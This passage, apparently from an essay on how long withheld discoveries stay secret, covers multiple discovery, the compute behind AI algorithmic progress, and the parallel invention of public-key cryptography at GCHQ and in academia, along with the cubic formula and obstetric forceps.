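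Other evidence also suggests that more important work is duplicated more often. Protein structures in races received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Hagstrom found that scientists whose work was often cited were more likely to have lost a discovery to someone else, and Clancy notes that this held after allowing for how much they published. Cotropia and Schwartz found that examiners used valuable patents more often to reject later applications. Their measures of value included whether the owner kept paying the renewal fees and whether the patent ended up in court. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the protein predictions because they measure importance after the event, and a patent known to be valuable may attract imitators as well as independent inventors.

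Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10 per cent chance each year of being discovered by someone else. The chance that nobody else finds it within 20 years would then be only 12 per cent. The 10 per cent is hypothetical, but the figures for the most promising proteins make it plausible. He concludes that the main ideas in science and technology have many potential discoverers, while the details often have very few. This helps explain why long lists of famous multiple discoveries are easy to compile even though ordinary projects are seldom duplicated.

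Some discoveries look important only in retrospect. Clancy considers these the most fragile, because few people look for them, and if one researcher gives up, it may be a long time before another tries. This group could be large, judging by the protein data, where Hill and Stein's predictions explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in papers' citation rank. That figure may understate how well specialists can foresee importance, because they know things about a protein that a statistical model leaves out, and citations also depend on the authors and the journal. Even so, much of a result's importance may be hard to see in advance.

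A secret's value to its holder is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last. A team that secretly solves the structure of a protein from a new epidemic virus should expect rivals to solve it soon, because everyone in the field can see why it matters. But if a team finds an unexpected use for an obscure protein, nobody else may be looking for one, at least until the team's own use of the discovery gives others a hint.

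## What makes a discovery possible at a particular time?

A discovery usually needs several things, such as an idea, an instrument, a body of data or enough computing power. It becomes possible once the last of these is available. Everyone who lacked only that one can then begin, so several people often make the discovery independently soon afterwards.

The discovery of sunspots is an early example in which the last prerequisite was an instrument, the telescope. Thomas Harriot, an English astronomer, drew sunspots in his notebook on 8 December 1610. Johannes Fabricius saw them in the spring of 1611 and was the first to publish. Galileo saw them that spring or a few months earlier, and the Jesuit Christoph Scheiner saw them in the autumn. According to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*, Scheiner did not know about Harriot or Fabricius, and Graham (2000), writing for NASA, describes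 all four discoveries as independent. All four men used telescopes, which were very new. Harriot had made the first known drawing of the Moon through one on 26 July 1609, less than 17 months before he drew the sunspots.

People had seen sunspots without telescopes, and Chinese observers reported them as early as the fifth century BC. But according to the American Physical Society, a monk who recorded one in 807 mistook it for Mercury crossing the Sun, and Johannes Kepler made the same mistake in 1607. Mercury crosses in a few hours, whereas an observer with a telescope could follow groups of sunspots for days as they moved and changed shape. Harriot's drawings of sunspots stayed in his notebook, so they count as a withheld discovery, and others rediscovered the spots only a few months later.

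New concepts can have the same effect. Albert Einstein later said that special relativity had been "ripe for discovery in 1905". Hendrik Lorentz already had the equations that relate the measurements of observers moving at different speeds, and Henri Poincaré had taken them further. Einstein said he knew only Lorentz's work of 1895 and had reached his result independently of the rest. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the remark.

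Data can take much longer to accumulate. In the 1890s Edward Maunder, an astronomer at Greenwich, identified a period from 1645 to 1715 when sunspots had almost disappeared. The website Deadly Curious points out that Maunder relied on records going back to the generation of Fabricius and Galileo. An astronomer in 1660 could not have made this discovery, however good the telescope.

### Computing power

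For much of modern AI, the last prerequisite was computing power. An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. If the inputs to a layer are x₁ to xₙ, unit i computes

yᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

and passes a simple function of yᵢ to the next layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications for every example, and none of them has to wait for the result of another. A machine that can do thousands of them at once therefore has a large advantage.

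By 1989, researchers had most of the algorithms they needed to train neural networks with many layers, including backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's weights. But Hooker (2020) explains in *The Hardware Lottery* that these networks were impractical to train on ordinary processors, which worked through instructions largely in sequence and moved data to and from memory through a single channel. Graphics processors made the algorithms effective because they could do many simple operations in parallel. Engineers had designed them for video games and animation, and researchers began to train neural networks on them in the 2000s.

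The experiment in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) used a plain network and "good old" backpropagation, with graphics cards and artificially distorted training images. The network misread 0.35 per cent of a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with a record of 0.40 per cent set by a more specialised design in 2003. The improvement was small, but it needed no new learning algorithm. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported that graphics processors were more than 50 times faster than standard ones for large, deep networks. At that rate, a week of training on a graphics card would take about a year on a standard processor. Hooker adds that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with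 two cores and four graphics processors.

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her earliest example is the analytical engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he could not make the parts precisely enough. By Hooker's account, engineers rediscovered its main ideas about a century later, when they had the electronics to show that the ideas worked.

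She acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Slow processors were also not the only problem for neural network researchers, who lacked convenient software until the 1990s. But the argument explains why an idea can be in print for decades without anyone knowing how good it is. In such a field, the valuable secret may be that a known method works when run on a big enough machine.

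Researchers may be missing other good ideas because those ideas run poorly on current hardware. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for the Transformer, the design behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect alternatives that might be better. A company that secretly found such an alternative might have few rivals, but it would struggle to profit from the idea unless it could design its own chips, which Hooker says typically takes two to three years and $30–80 million.

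### How much computing does a new AI method need?

If computing power limits who can make a discovery, the size of the experiments matters. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett estimated how many arithmetic operations the original paper's experiments used and how fast the hardware was. In the table, speed is measured in H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

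| Innovation | Year | Operations | Hardware speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into word fragments | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| The Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| PTD-P, which divides training among many chips | 2021 | Negligible | 480 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, which balance model size against data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | No estimate |
| Multi-token prediction, which predicts several words ahead | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | No estimate |

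Nine of the 36 discoveries needed hardly any computing operations. Most of these were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. Researchers could check them without training a whole model, although some checks required hundreds of chips. For the others, the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Since a dollar buys only about 1.3 times as much computing as it did a year earlier, the cost of the experiments has roughly doubled annually.

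Barnett then calculated how many of the innovations would have been possible under strict limits on computing. A cap equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that such caps alone would be unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that US controls on chip exports were unlikely to slow the invention of new algorithms in rival countries.

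The fraction that survives is probably lower for recent work. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 in Barnett's table used at least 6.6 × 10²² operations, more than 1,600 times as many as the Transformer. But well-funded researchers have little reason to economise, so they may have used far more computing than they needed. The figures also leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that a method still helps in larger models. The sample contains only published methods. Secrecy is meant to protect the unpublished ones inside closed companies, and Barnett notes that those could have different requirements.

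### Improvements that appear only at large scale

A small laboratory may also try the right idea without noticing how good it is. One study estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the best-known improvements, and could account for a factor of less than 10.

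Most of the gap disappears if f grows with C. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, which processes text one word at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. When they extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, switching to the Transformer gave a gain of 352. Chinchilla scaling, which trains a model on more data relative to its size, multiplied this by 3.7, and the remaining improvements multiplied it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, logarithms give each one's share:

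log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Two changes account for 88 per cent of the estimated progress. The exact numbers are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in the trend would grow over such a long extrapolation. The researchers also thought that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM.

Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* to show how a method's benefit can depend on scale. A method might save only about 10 per cent at 10²⁰ operations but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Anyone who tested it at the smaller scale could reasonably give up on it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing make such improvements harder to discover as well as harder to use.

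Barnett's data suggest that many groups could have rediscovered the Transformer, but far fewer could have found the Chinchilla scaling rule, because finding it took much larger experiments. The Transformer was clearly better than earlier designs even in small experiments, and its inventors needed only one machine with eight graphics processors. The Chinchilla rule and the older scaling rule gave similar results at the scales researchers had first tested, and differed only in larger models. The Chinchilla experiments used about 2,600 times as many operations as the Transformer experiments.

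### Inventions that came late

The prerequisites for a discovery can all exist without anyone using them. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls inventions that came long after they were possible "ideas behind their time", and Roots of Progress' *Why did it take so long* collects attempts to explain the delays.

The flying shuttle is one of the clearest cases of an invention that was possible long before anyone made it. Weavers used to pass the shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread, through the loom from hand to hand. In 1733 John Kay added a wooden box on each side to catch it and a string to jerk it across. The historian Anton Howes, in *Is innovation in human nature*, points out that Kay needed no science or special skill, and that millions of weavers over some 5,000 years had had the same materials and a reason to work faster. Howes thinks it never occurred to them to look for an improvement.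 He saw the same thing at a conference where the name tags kept flipping over and only one of the hundreds of people there wrote their name on the back.

The bicycle is a more disputed example. Crawford (2019) traces human-powered vehicles to a design from the early 1400s. For centuries inventors tried to build four-wheeled carriages, which were too heavy, until Karl von Drais made a two-wheeled wooden "running machine" in 1817. It became a fad in Europe, but pedals did not catch on until the 1860s. The first commercially successful bicycle with a chain appeared in 1885. Crawford argues that better metalworking was probably necessary for a practical bicycle but not for early experiments. But an invention can seem to have come later than it could have because a historian has overlooked something it needed. After Crawford published, readers pointed out that even Drais's machine apparently had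 brass bearings to reduce friction.

Crawford believes that gaps of several decades between an invention becoming possible and someone making it are now much rarer, because companies and investors fund several teams as soon as an invention looks feasible. That is plausible for inventions that people can see coming, but we can be less confident about simple ideas that nobody has thought of, because we cannot count them.

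### Discoveries with no close rival

The LessWrong discussion began with a request for discoveries "which nobody else was anywhere close to figuring out". One candidate was Barbara McClintock's finding in the 1940s that some genetic elements move around the chromosomes of maize. Most geneticists dismissed it until molecular biologists confirmed it decades later. Other candidates were Claude Shannon's information theory and Georg Cantor's set theory.

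Many of the suggested examples of discoveries without rivals are doubtful. One contributor proposed Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, but several other people had similar ideas in the early twentieth century. Contributors disagreed about general relativity. One removed it from a list of candidates, saying it had several discoverers, while another argued that the two people who came close, Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert, had been following Einstein's work. One contributor observed that it is hard to confirm that a discovery had no rivals unless people ignored it for a long time. People ignored Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance for over thirty years after he published them in 1866, and then three botanists reported them in 1900.

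The shape of the Earth may be the most striking case. The discussion quotes an article on Jesuit missionaries in China, which says the Earth was found to be a sphere only once, in Greece in the fourth century BC, and that everyone else learnt this indirectly from Aristotle. The idea gained influence in China only some two thousand years later, after scholars translated Western texts. Chinese astronomers were skilled observers and could see the Earth's round shadow on the Moon during an eclipse, as Aristotle had. If the article is right, people can have the evidence they need for a discovery and still not make it for two thousand years.

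A discovery cannot be made before its prerequisites exist. Once they do, it tends to come promptly if people are already looking for it, or if a new tool makes it hard to miss, as the telescope did with sunspots. Otherwise it can take a very long time.

### Shared and scarce prerequisites

The holder of a secret can roughly judge how long it might last from when the discovery became possible. If a new chip or a newly published theorem made it possible only last year, other people who wanted the same result probably started at about the same time. Suppose that each rival group has a 10 per cent chance of success in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds within the year rises from 10 per cent with one group to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, with ten working independently.

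If everything needed for the discovery had been available for fifty years, the holder's success is much weaker evidence of whether anyone else is close. Such a secret might last a long time, but it may also be easy to copy once it gets out. Crawford's example is the cotton gin, a wooden box with wire mesh and a toothed drum, which plantation owners built by hand as soon as they knew the concept.

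A scarce prerequisite protects a secret by keeping the number of searchers small. In AI, it is increasingly computing power. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes a model in which the rate of progress in AI software is proportional to

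(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

In this model, a rival with as many researchers but a tenth of the computing power would progress about 35 per cent as fast. That would be a serious handicap, but the rival would still reach the same point if it kept going.

The protection also weakens as computing gets cheaper or methods need less of it. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Forum user backslashN (2026) called this bad news in *backslashN's Shortform* for plans to publish new algorithms and rely on monitoring large computer clusters, since smaller clusters might soon be enough to use those algorithms. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded that figure.

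Finding a new method usually takes less computing power than training a frontier model. If Barnett's trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. That is more than most university groups have, but 10 to 100 times less than companies used for training frontier models in 2025. A leading AI company could therefore expect hardware requirements to exclude many academic rivals, but not its main competitors.

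## How was public-key cryptography found twice?

Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Staff at GCHQ worked out how to do it between 1970 and 1974 and kept the results secret. American academics worked it out between 1974 and 1977 and published it. Neither group needed scarce equipment, and the number theory they used was centuries old. The main obstacle was that almost everyone thought such a method was impossible.

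### The key-distribution problem

In a conventional cipher, the sender and receiver share a key, a string of digits that controls how the cipher scrambles and unscrambles a message. The key has to reach both of them by a secure route, such as a courier, before they can exchange encrypted messages. If every pair in a network of n people needs its own key, the network needs n(n − 1)/2 keys. Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, put this at about 5,000 keys for a hundred people and half a million for a thousand.

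GCHQ cared about the problem because the armed forces were struggling to manage vast numbers of keys. The academics were thinking about business. Diffie and Hellman argued in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) that companies would not wait for a courier to deliver a key before contacting a new customer.

### The discovery at GCHQ

James Ellis of GCHQ at first shared the usual view that sender and receiver must share a secret, since otherwise an interceptor could read whatever the receiver could. He changed his mind after finding an October 1944 Bell Telephone Laboratories report on secret telephone calls. In its scheme, the receiver adds noise to the line to drown out the speaker, then subtracts the same noise from what arrives. The speaker never needs to know what the noise was. The scheme was impractical, and a contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange points out that an eavesdropper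 who measured both voltage and current could defeat it. But Ellis learned from it that the receiver could be the one to hide the message.

In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, Ellis recalled wondering in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work the same way. He proved in a few minutes that, in principle, it could. In *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, Ellis (1970) treated cipher machines as enormous look-up tables. His system has three tables, M₁, M₂ and M₃, and the interceptor may have copies of all three.

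1. The receiver picks a random number k, looks up x = M₁(k) and sends x.
2. The sender looks up z = M₂(x, p), where p is the message, and sends z.
3. The receiver looks up p = M₃(k, z).

The entries in M₁ and M₂ are in random order, so an interceptor who has x and z can find k or p only by searching. If the numbers are 100 bits long, the search could take 2¹⁰⁰ trials. M₃ contains the entries needed to reverse M₂ for someone who knows k. Nobody could build such tables, because the larger ones would have 2²⁰⁰ entries. Ellis had shown only that the idea was not contradictory, and GCHQ still needed functions that a machine could calculate.

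Ellis's colleagues had no success for almost four years. In 1973 Nick Patterson, a GCHQ mathematician, described the problem to Clifford Cocks, who had just joined the agency after leaving a doctorate in number theory. Cocks found the basis of a solution overnight, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. He said it helped that he did not realise how many people had tried and failed. On 20 November he set out the method in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). Two months later his colleague Malcolm Williamson produced another method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974).

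### The discovery in the open

In autumn 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a term paper on how two people could agree on a key while an eavesdropper listened. His lecturer couldn't understand the proposal or his rewrites of it, so Merkle dropped the course and kept working on the idea alone.

In Merkle's method, Alice sends Bob a million puzzles, each a weakly encrypted message containing a different key. Bob picks one at random and solves it by brute force, which takes about half a million attempts. He then uses the key inside to encrypt a standard test message, and Alice tries her million keys until she finds the one that fits. An eavesdropper does not know which puzzle Bob chose, and so has to solve about half of them. Diffie estimated that Bob would need about a minute and an eavesdropper with a similar computer about a year.

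Whitfield Diffie, working with Martin Hellman at Stanford, wanted to solve key distribution. He also wanted a way to sign a digital message when anyone can copy it perfectly, a problem that does not appear in Cocks's or Williamson's papers. In May 1975 he realised that one kind of function would solve both problems. Anyone could calculate it, but only the owner of a secret "trap door" could reverse it. Other people could encrypt messages to the owner with the function. The owner could sign a message by applying the reverse function, and anyone could check the signature by applying the forward one.

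Diffie and Hellman did not yet have such a function. They circulated a paper about the idea in December 1975, and when Merkle saw it he sent them his own work. Merkle had separated key distribution from signatures, which made key distribution look easier to solve. In May 1976 Hellman found a practical way for two people to agree on a key, and he and Diffie published it that November.

The paper reached the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the autumn of 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman spent several months looking for the missing trap-door function. Rivest proposed ideas and Adleman tried to break them. They described their solution, now called RSA after their initials, in a memo dated 4 April 1977.

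### Cocks's scheme and RSA

Cocks's scheme and RSA both rely on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. In Cocks's version, the receiver chooses primes p and q, making sure that neither divides the other minus one, and sends out their product N. The sender encrypts a message M, which is a number smaller than N, as

C = M^N mod N

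where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. The receiver, who knows p and q, finds numbers p′ and q′ such that

pp′ ≡ 1 (mod q − 1) and qq′ ≡ 1 (mod p − 1)

and recovers the message from

M ≡ C^(p′) (mod q) and M ≡ C^(q′) (mod p)

This works because, by Fermat's little theorem, M^q ≡ M (mod q) for any prime q. Since N = pq, C ≡ M^p (mod q). Raising this to the power p′ gives M^(pp′), which is M again modulo q, because adding a multiple of q − 1 to a positive exponent doesn't change the result modulo q. The same reasoning works for p.

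If p = 5, q = 7 and M = 3, then N = 35. The number 3³⁵ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The only number below 35 with both remainders is 12, so the ciphertext is 12. To decrypt it, the receiver uses p′ = 5, because 5 × 5 is one more than a multiple of 6, and q′ = 3, because 7 × 3 is one more than a multiple of 4. 12⁵ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 12³ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so the message is 3. Anyone can factorise 35, but not the product of two primes with hundreds of digits.

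In RSA the receiver also publishes an exponent e, and keeps a matching exponent d for which

ed ≡ 1 (mod (p − 1)(q − 1))

Encryption is C = M^e mod N, and decryption is M = C^d mod N. If e = N, the encryption step is the same as Cocks's. In the example, (p − 1)(q − 1) is 24 and d is 11, because 35 × 11 = 385 = 16 × 24 + 1. The remainder when 12^11 is divided by 35 is again 3.

Ellis called the differences between Cocks's method and RSA superficial. With RSA, the receiver can choose a small e to make encryption faster. Cocks's method decrypts separately with p and q, which takes less computing, and RSA users later adopted the same shortcut.

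### Williamson's methods and the Diffie–Hellman exchange

Williamson's 1974 method resembles sending a box back and forth with two padlocks. The sender locks the box, the receiver adds a second lock, the sender removes the first, and the receiver removes the second. Instead of using locks, the sender and receiver each raise the message, written as a number, to a secret power. The method works because they can apply these powers in either order and get the same result.

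The exchange that Hellman found in May 1976 produces a shared key rather than carrying a message. Alice and Bob agree publicly on a prime q and a base g. Alice chooses a secret number a and sends g^a mod q, and Bob chooses a secret number b and sends g^b mod q. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power, so both arrive at g^(ab) mod q and can use it as the key for a conventional cipher. If q = 11, g = 2, a = 3 and b = 4, they send each other 8 and 5, and both calculate 4.

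An eavesdropper would have to work out which power of g produced one of the numbers. Diffie and Hellman estimated that with a 200-bit prime, each calculation by Alice or Bob would take at most 400 multiplications, while the eavesdropper would need about 10³⁰ operations, a far bigger advantage than Merkle's puzzles gave.

Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, described the same exchange, except that he allowed a wider choice of number systems.

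| | Williamson, January 1974 | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transmission | M^k | g^a | g^a |
| Second transmission | M^(kl) | g^b | g^b |
| Third transmission | M^l | None | None |
| Result | The receiver has the message M | Both have the key g^(ab) | Both have the key g^(ab) |

Schneier wrote in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) that Williamson invented something "remarkably similar to Diffie-Hellman" in 1974. But Williamson's paper of January 1974 contains only the three-step method. His first dated account of the exchange is from 10 August 1976, about three months after Hellman's discovery. Ellis recalled that Williamson had thought of it much earlier than he wrote it down, and Williamson described the 1976 paper as much delayed. Ellis was probably right, but he gave no date for the idea.

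### How long did each rediscovery take?

| GCHQ's discovery | Open discovery | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis's existence argument, January 1970 | Merkle's proposal, autumn 1974 | About 4 years 9 months |
| Ellis's existence argument, January 1970 | Diffie's trap-door idea, May 1975 | 5 years 4 months |
| Cocks's scheme, 20 November 1973 | RSA memo, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4½ months |
| Williamson's three-step method, 21 January 1974 | Hellman's exchange, May 1976 | 2 years 4 months |
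| Williamson's exchange, 10 August 1976 | Hellman's exchange, May 1976 | Hellman first by about 3 months |

Merkle has a good claim to be the first to rediscover Ellis's idea. His paper, *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels*, argues that people can communicate securely without first sending a key in secret, which is what Ellis had set out to show. Diffie's idea is closer to the system GCHQ eventually designed on paper, so the longer interval, ending with Diffie, is also defensible.

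Comparing Cocks's scheme with RSA gives the most reliable estimate of GCHQ's lead, because both have exact dates and their mathematics is nearly identical. The estimate for Williamson depends on how similar two discoveries must be to count as the same. His three-step method and Hellman's exchange both let strangers start a secret conversation, so one could replace the other in use. If that is similar enough, GCHQ was more than two years ahead, but if only the same exchange counts, it has no documented lead.

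The larger figure of six years in *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) is the time from Ellis's idea to the publication of *New Directions in Cryptography*, so it includes the year and a half between Diffie's discovery and its publication.

### How independent were the two groups?

There is strong evidence that the academics did not learn of GCHQ's work. The US National Security Agency (NSA) considered the Diffie–Hellman technique classified and would have had good reason to look for a leak. Yet it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to classified material, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*. Diffie also described a quite different route to the idea, which involved thinking about computer passwords and about radar systems that challenge an aircraft to identify itself. Two Stanford colleagues had suggested calculations that are easy to do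 but hard to reverse. John Gill's was raising a number to a power in modular arithmetic, and Donald Knuth's was multiplying two primes.

In the early 1980s, Diffie first heard from remarks by the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, that an intelligence agency might have discovered public-key cryptography before he did. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the NSA's history centre, describes Diffie's visit to Ellis in 1982, seven years after Diffie's own discovery. They went to a pub in Cheltenham and drank three pints of strong cider each. Diffie suddenly asked Ellis how he had invented non-secret encryption, and Ellis replied, "that is what you did".

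It is less certain that Williamson developed his exchange independently of Diffie and Hellman. Bomgardner writes that Ellis had commented on their work in a classified paper by July 1976. Diffie says that he and Hellman had added their new exchange to a conference talk in June and circulated it in a preprint. Williamson could have heard of it before he wrote his August paper, although the exchange was a natural simplification of his 1974 method and he did not cite Diffie and Hellman.

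The academics did not work independently of one another. According to Communications of the ACM, Rivest said that Diffie and Hellman's paper stimulated the work on RSA. Hellman had Merkle's version of the problem, just as Cocks and Williamson had Ellis's. The intervals in the table therefore describe one rediscovery in several stages. If Diffie and Hellman had kept their paper to themselves, the MIT group might not have started when it did, and Cocks's scheme could have stayed secret for longer.

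### Was GCHQ's claim genuine?

Historians had reason to be careful about the discoveries GCHQ announced in December 1997, because the agency put retyped papers on the web and would not supply the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told Campbell that this was "thoroughly unsatisfactory", since someone could have improved the wording or dates. The security researcher Ross Anderson suggested that GCHQ might have altered the papers to credit them to CESG, its communications security arm, at a time when GCHQ's own existence was secret.

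A contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange noticed that Williamson's 1974 paper says Cocks's method transmits two bits for every bit of message, while Cocks's note describes almost no expansion. A simple explanation is that, for a single-block message, the two people transmit N and the ciphertext, each about as long as the message.

Later documents removed most of the doubt. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reported that GCHQ released two of Ellis's 1970 papers in 2016. The scan of Ellis's main report is marked "SECRET". GCHQ also briefly published a scan of Cocks's note, and both scans closely match the retyped versions.

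Williamson's papers were not among those scans, but Bomgardner describes an internal NSA memo of 15 October 1976 that mentions Williamson's 1974 paper. The memo, with the subject line "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret", was written more than twenty years before GCHQ said anything in public, which is hard to explain unless the British work was real.

The evidence for an even earlier discovery at the NSA is much weaker. Inman claimed that the agency had found public-key cryptography a decade before the academics. The Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* reports that Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, pointed out that Inman never substantiated this. GCHQ shared Cocks's work with its allies, so Inman may have been thinking of British papers. If Inman's claim was right, the discovery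 stayed secret for longer than the table shows.

### What did secrecy achieve?

GCHQ made little use of its discovery. Ellis had hoped to save money on distributing keys, but Cocks told Chalkdust that the agency studied his method seriously and decided, correctly, that it was too expensive. Computers of the time would have needed special hardware to run it, and even then it would have been slow. Williamson estimated in 1976 that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. He thought existing technology was adequate, but he had begun to doubt the theory because he could not prove the method was secure.

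Diffie and Hellman had no proof either, but they had many people trying to break the new systems. In 1976 Merkle began work on a third system, based on finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total, and he offered $100 to anyone who could break it. Shamir broke it in 1982. Two years later Ernie Brickell won $1,000 for breaking a stronger version. By contrast, Williamson could show his work only to people with clearance, and he said in his 1976 paper that he lacked the background to follow some of the relevant mathematics.

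GCHQ probably protected very little intelligence by keeping Cocks's scheme from the public for three years or so. Secrecy could have helped by keeping good encryption from the people GCHQ was spying on, and in 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler worried that public-key products would make the agency's work harder. But Cocks said hardly anyone outside governments used cryptography in the early 1970s, and according to Schneier the first military device to use public keys did not appear until the 1980s.

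Schneier thought that GCHQ had missed the significance of its own work. He was wrong to claim that it did not see non-secret encryption as a solution to key management, since Ellis had mentioned "remote key setting" as a very valuable use in 1970. His claim that digital signatures had not occurred to the British was better supported. GCHQ also did not foresee how many private companies would want to communicate securely, and Cocks admitted that he had no idea where the technology would go.

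Cocks learned of RSA from *Scientific American*. The inventors who published received the credit, and industry built on their work. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman won the 2002 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Diffie and Hellman won the 2015 award. GCHQ's security arm eventually sold an email system based on public keys, but Campbell says the system did not draw on the agency's early research.

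GCHQ stayed silent for twenty years after RSA appeared. The method was already public, so the silence could conceal only that GCHQ had found it first. According to LinuxSecurity's summary of an interview with Cocks and a former GCHQ chief scientist, the agency didn't want to reveal how closely it worked with the NSA. GCHQ declassified the work because Cocks was about to give a public talk on cryptography and expected questions about his past.

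### Why one case cannot give a rate

The 3.4 years between Cocks's discovery and RSA are weak evidence of how long mathematical discoveries stay secret on average. Even if the hazard rate is constant, this single interval is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with any average from 11 months to 133 years. If the average were 11 months, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of waiting at least 3.4 years for a rediscovery. If it were 133 years, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of a rediscovery within 3.4 years.

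The case is also famous because somebody rediscovered the secret. Ellis explained that agencies normally reveal such work only after showing that they have nothing more to gain from hiding it. Rediscovery is one of the main reasons they have nothing more to gain, so secrets that outsiders never found are less likely to come out. Other cryptographic secrets from the same decade lasted much longer. IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, in the 1970s, but the technique did not appear in the open literature until around 1990.

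## How long did other withheld discoveries stay unknown?

Historians can date several other discoveries that one person or group kept private and someone else later made again. The time between the first discovery and the second ranges from zero to about a century. Each case is a kind of natural experiment in how long a discovery can stay unknown, but some of the later discoverers had a hint, and in a few cases nobody knows whether they worked independently.

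### The cubic equation and the obstetric forceps

In the early 1500s mathematicians had a formula for quadratic equations but not for cubic ones, and most of them thought a cubic formula was beyond human reason. Scipione del Ferro, a professor at Bologna, found a solution for equations of the form x³ + ax = b. *Sur la Resolution des Equations de Troisime et Quatrieme Degre* (2023) dates this to about 1515. In modern notation, the solution is

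x = ∛(b/2 + d) + ∛(b/2 − d), where d = √(b²/4 + a³/27)

Del Ferro never published his solution, but late in life he told it to his student Antonio Maria Fiore. Fiore boasted that he had it, and in 1535 he challenged the mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia to a public contest. *Cardano v Tartaglia* (Rothman, 2013) recounts that all thirty of Fiore's problems came down to this one type of equation. In one of them, a man sells a sapphire for 500 ducats, at a profit equal to the cube root of his capital. If the profit is x, then x³ + x = 500, and the formula gives about 7.9 ducats.

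Tartaglia found the method on the night of 12–13 February 1535 and solved all thirty problems within two hours. In 1543 the mathematician Girolamo Cardano and his student Ludovico Ferrari examined del Ferro's papers in Bologna. According to *Complex and Unpredictable Cardano* (2008), they found clear evidence that del Ferro had discovered the same solution as Tartaglia.

Tartaglia found the solution about 20 years after del Ferro, but he had a strong hint. Fiore's boasts suggested that a solution existed, and the contest gave Tartaglia a reason to look for it immediately. He had solved a different type of cubic several years earlier, so he might have succeeded without the hint, though probably later than February 1535.

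The Chamberlens, a family of English doctors, kept their forceps for delivering babies secret for about a century. White's 1878 lecture *The Obstetrical Forceps* dates the invention to the first half of the seventeenth century. The instrument became generally known only in the first half of the eighteenth, after two other practitioners, Chapman and Giffard, introduced a straight version.

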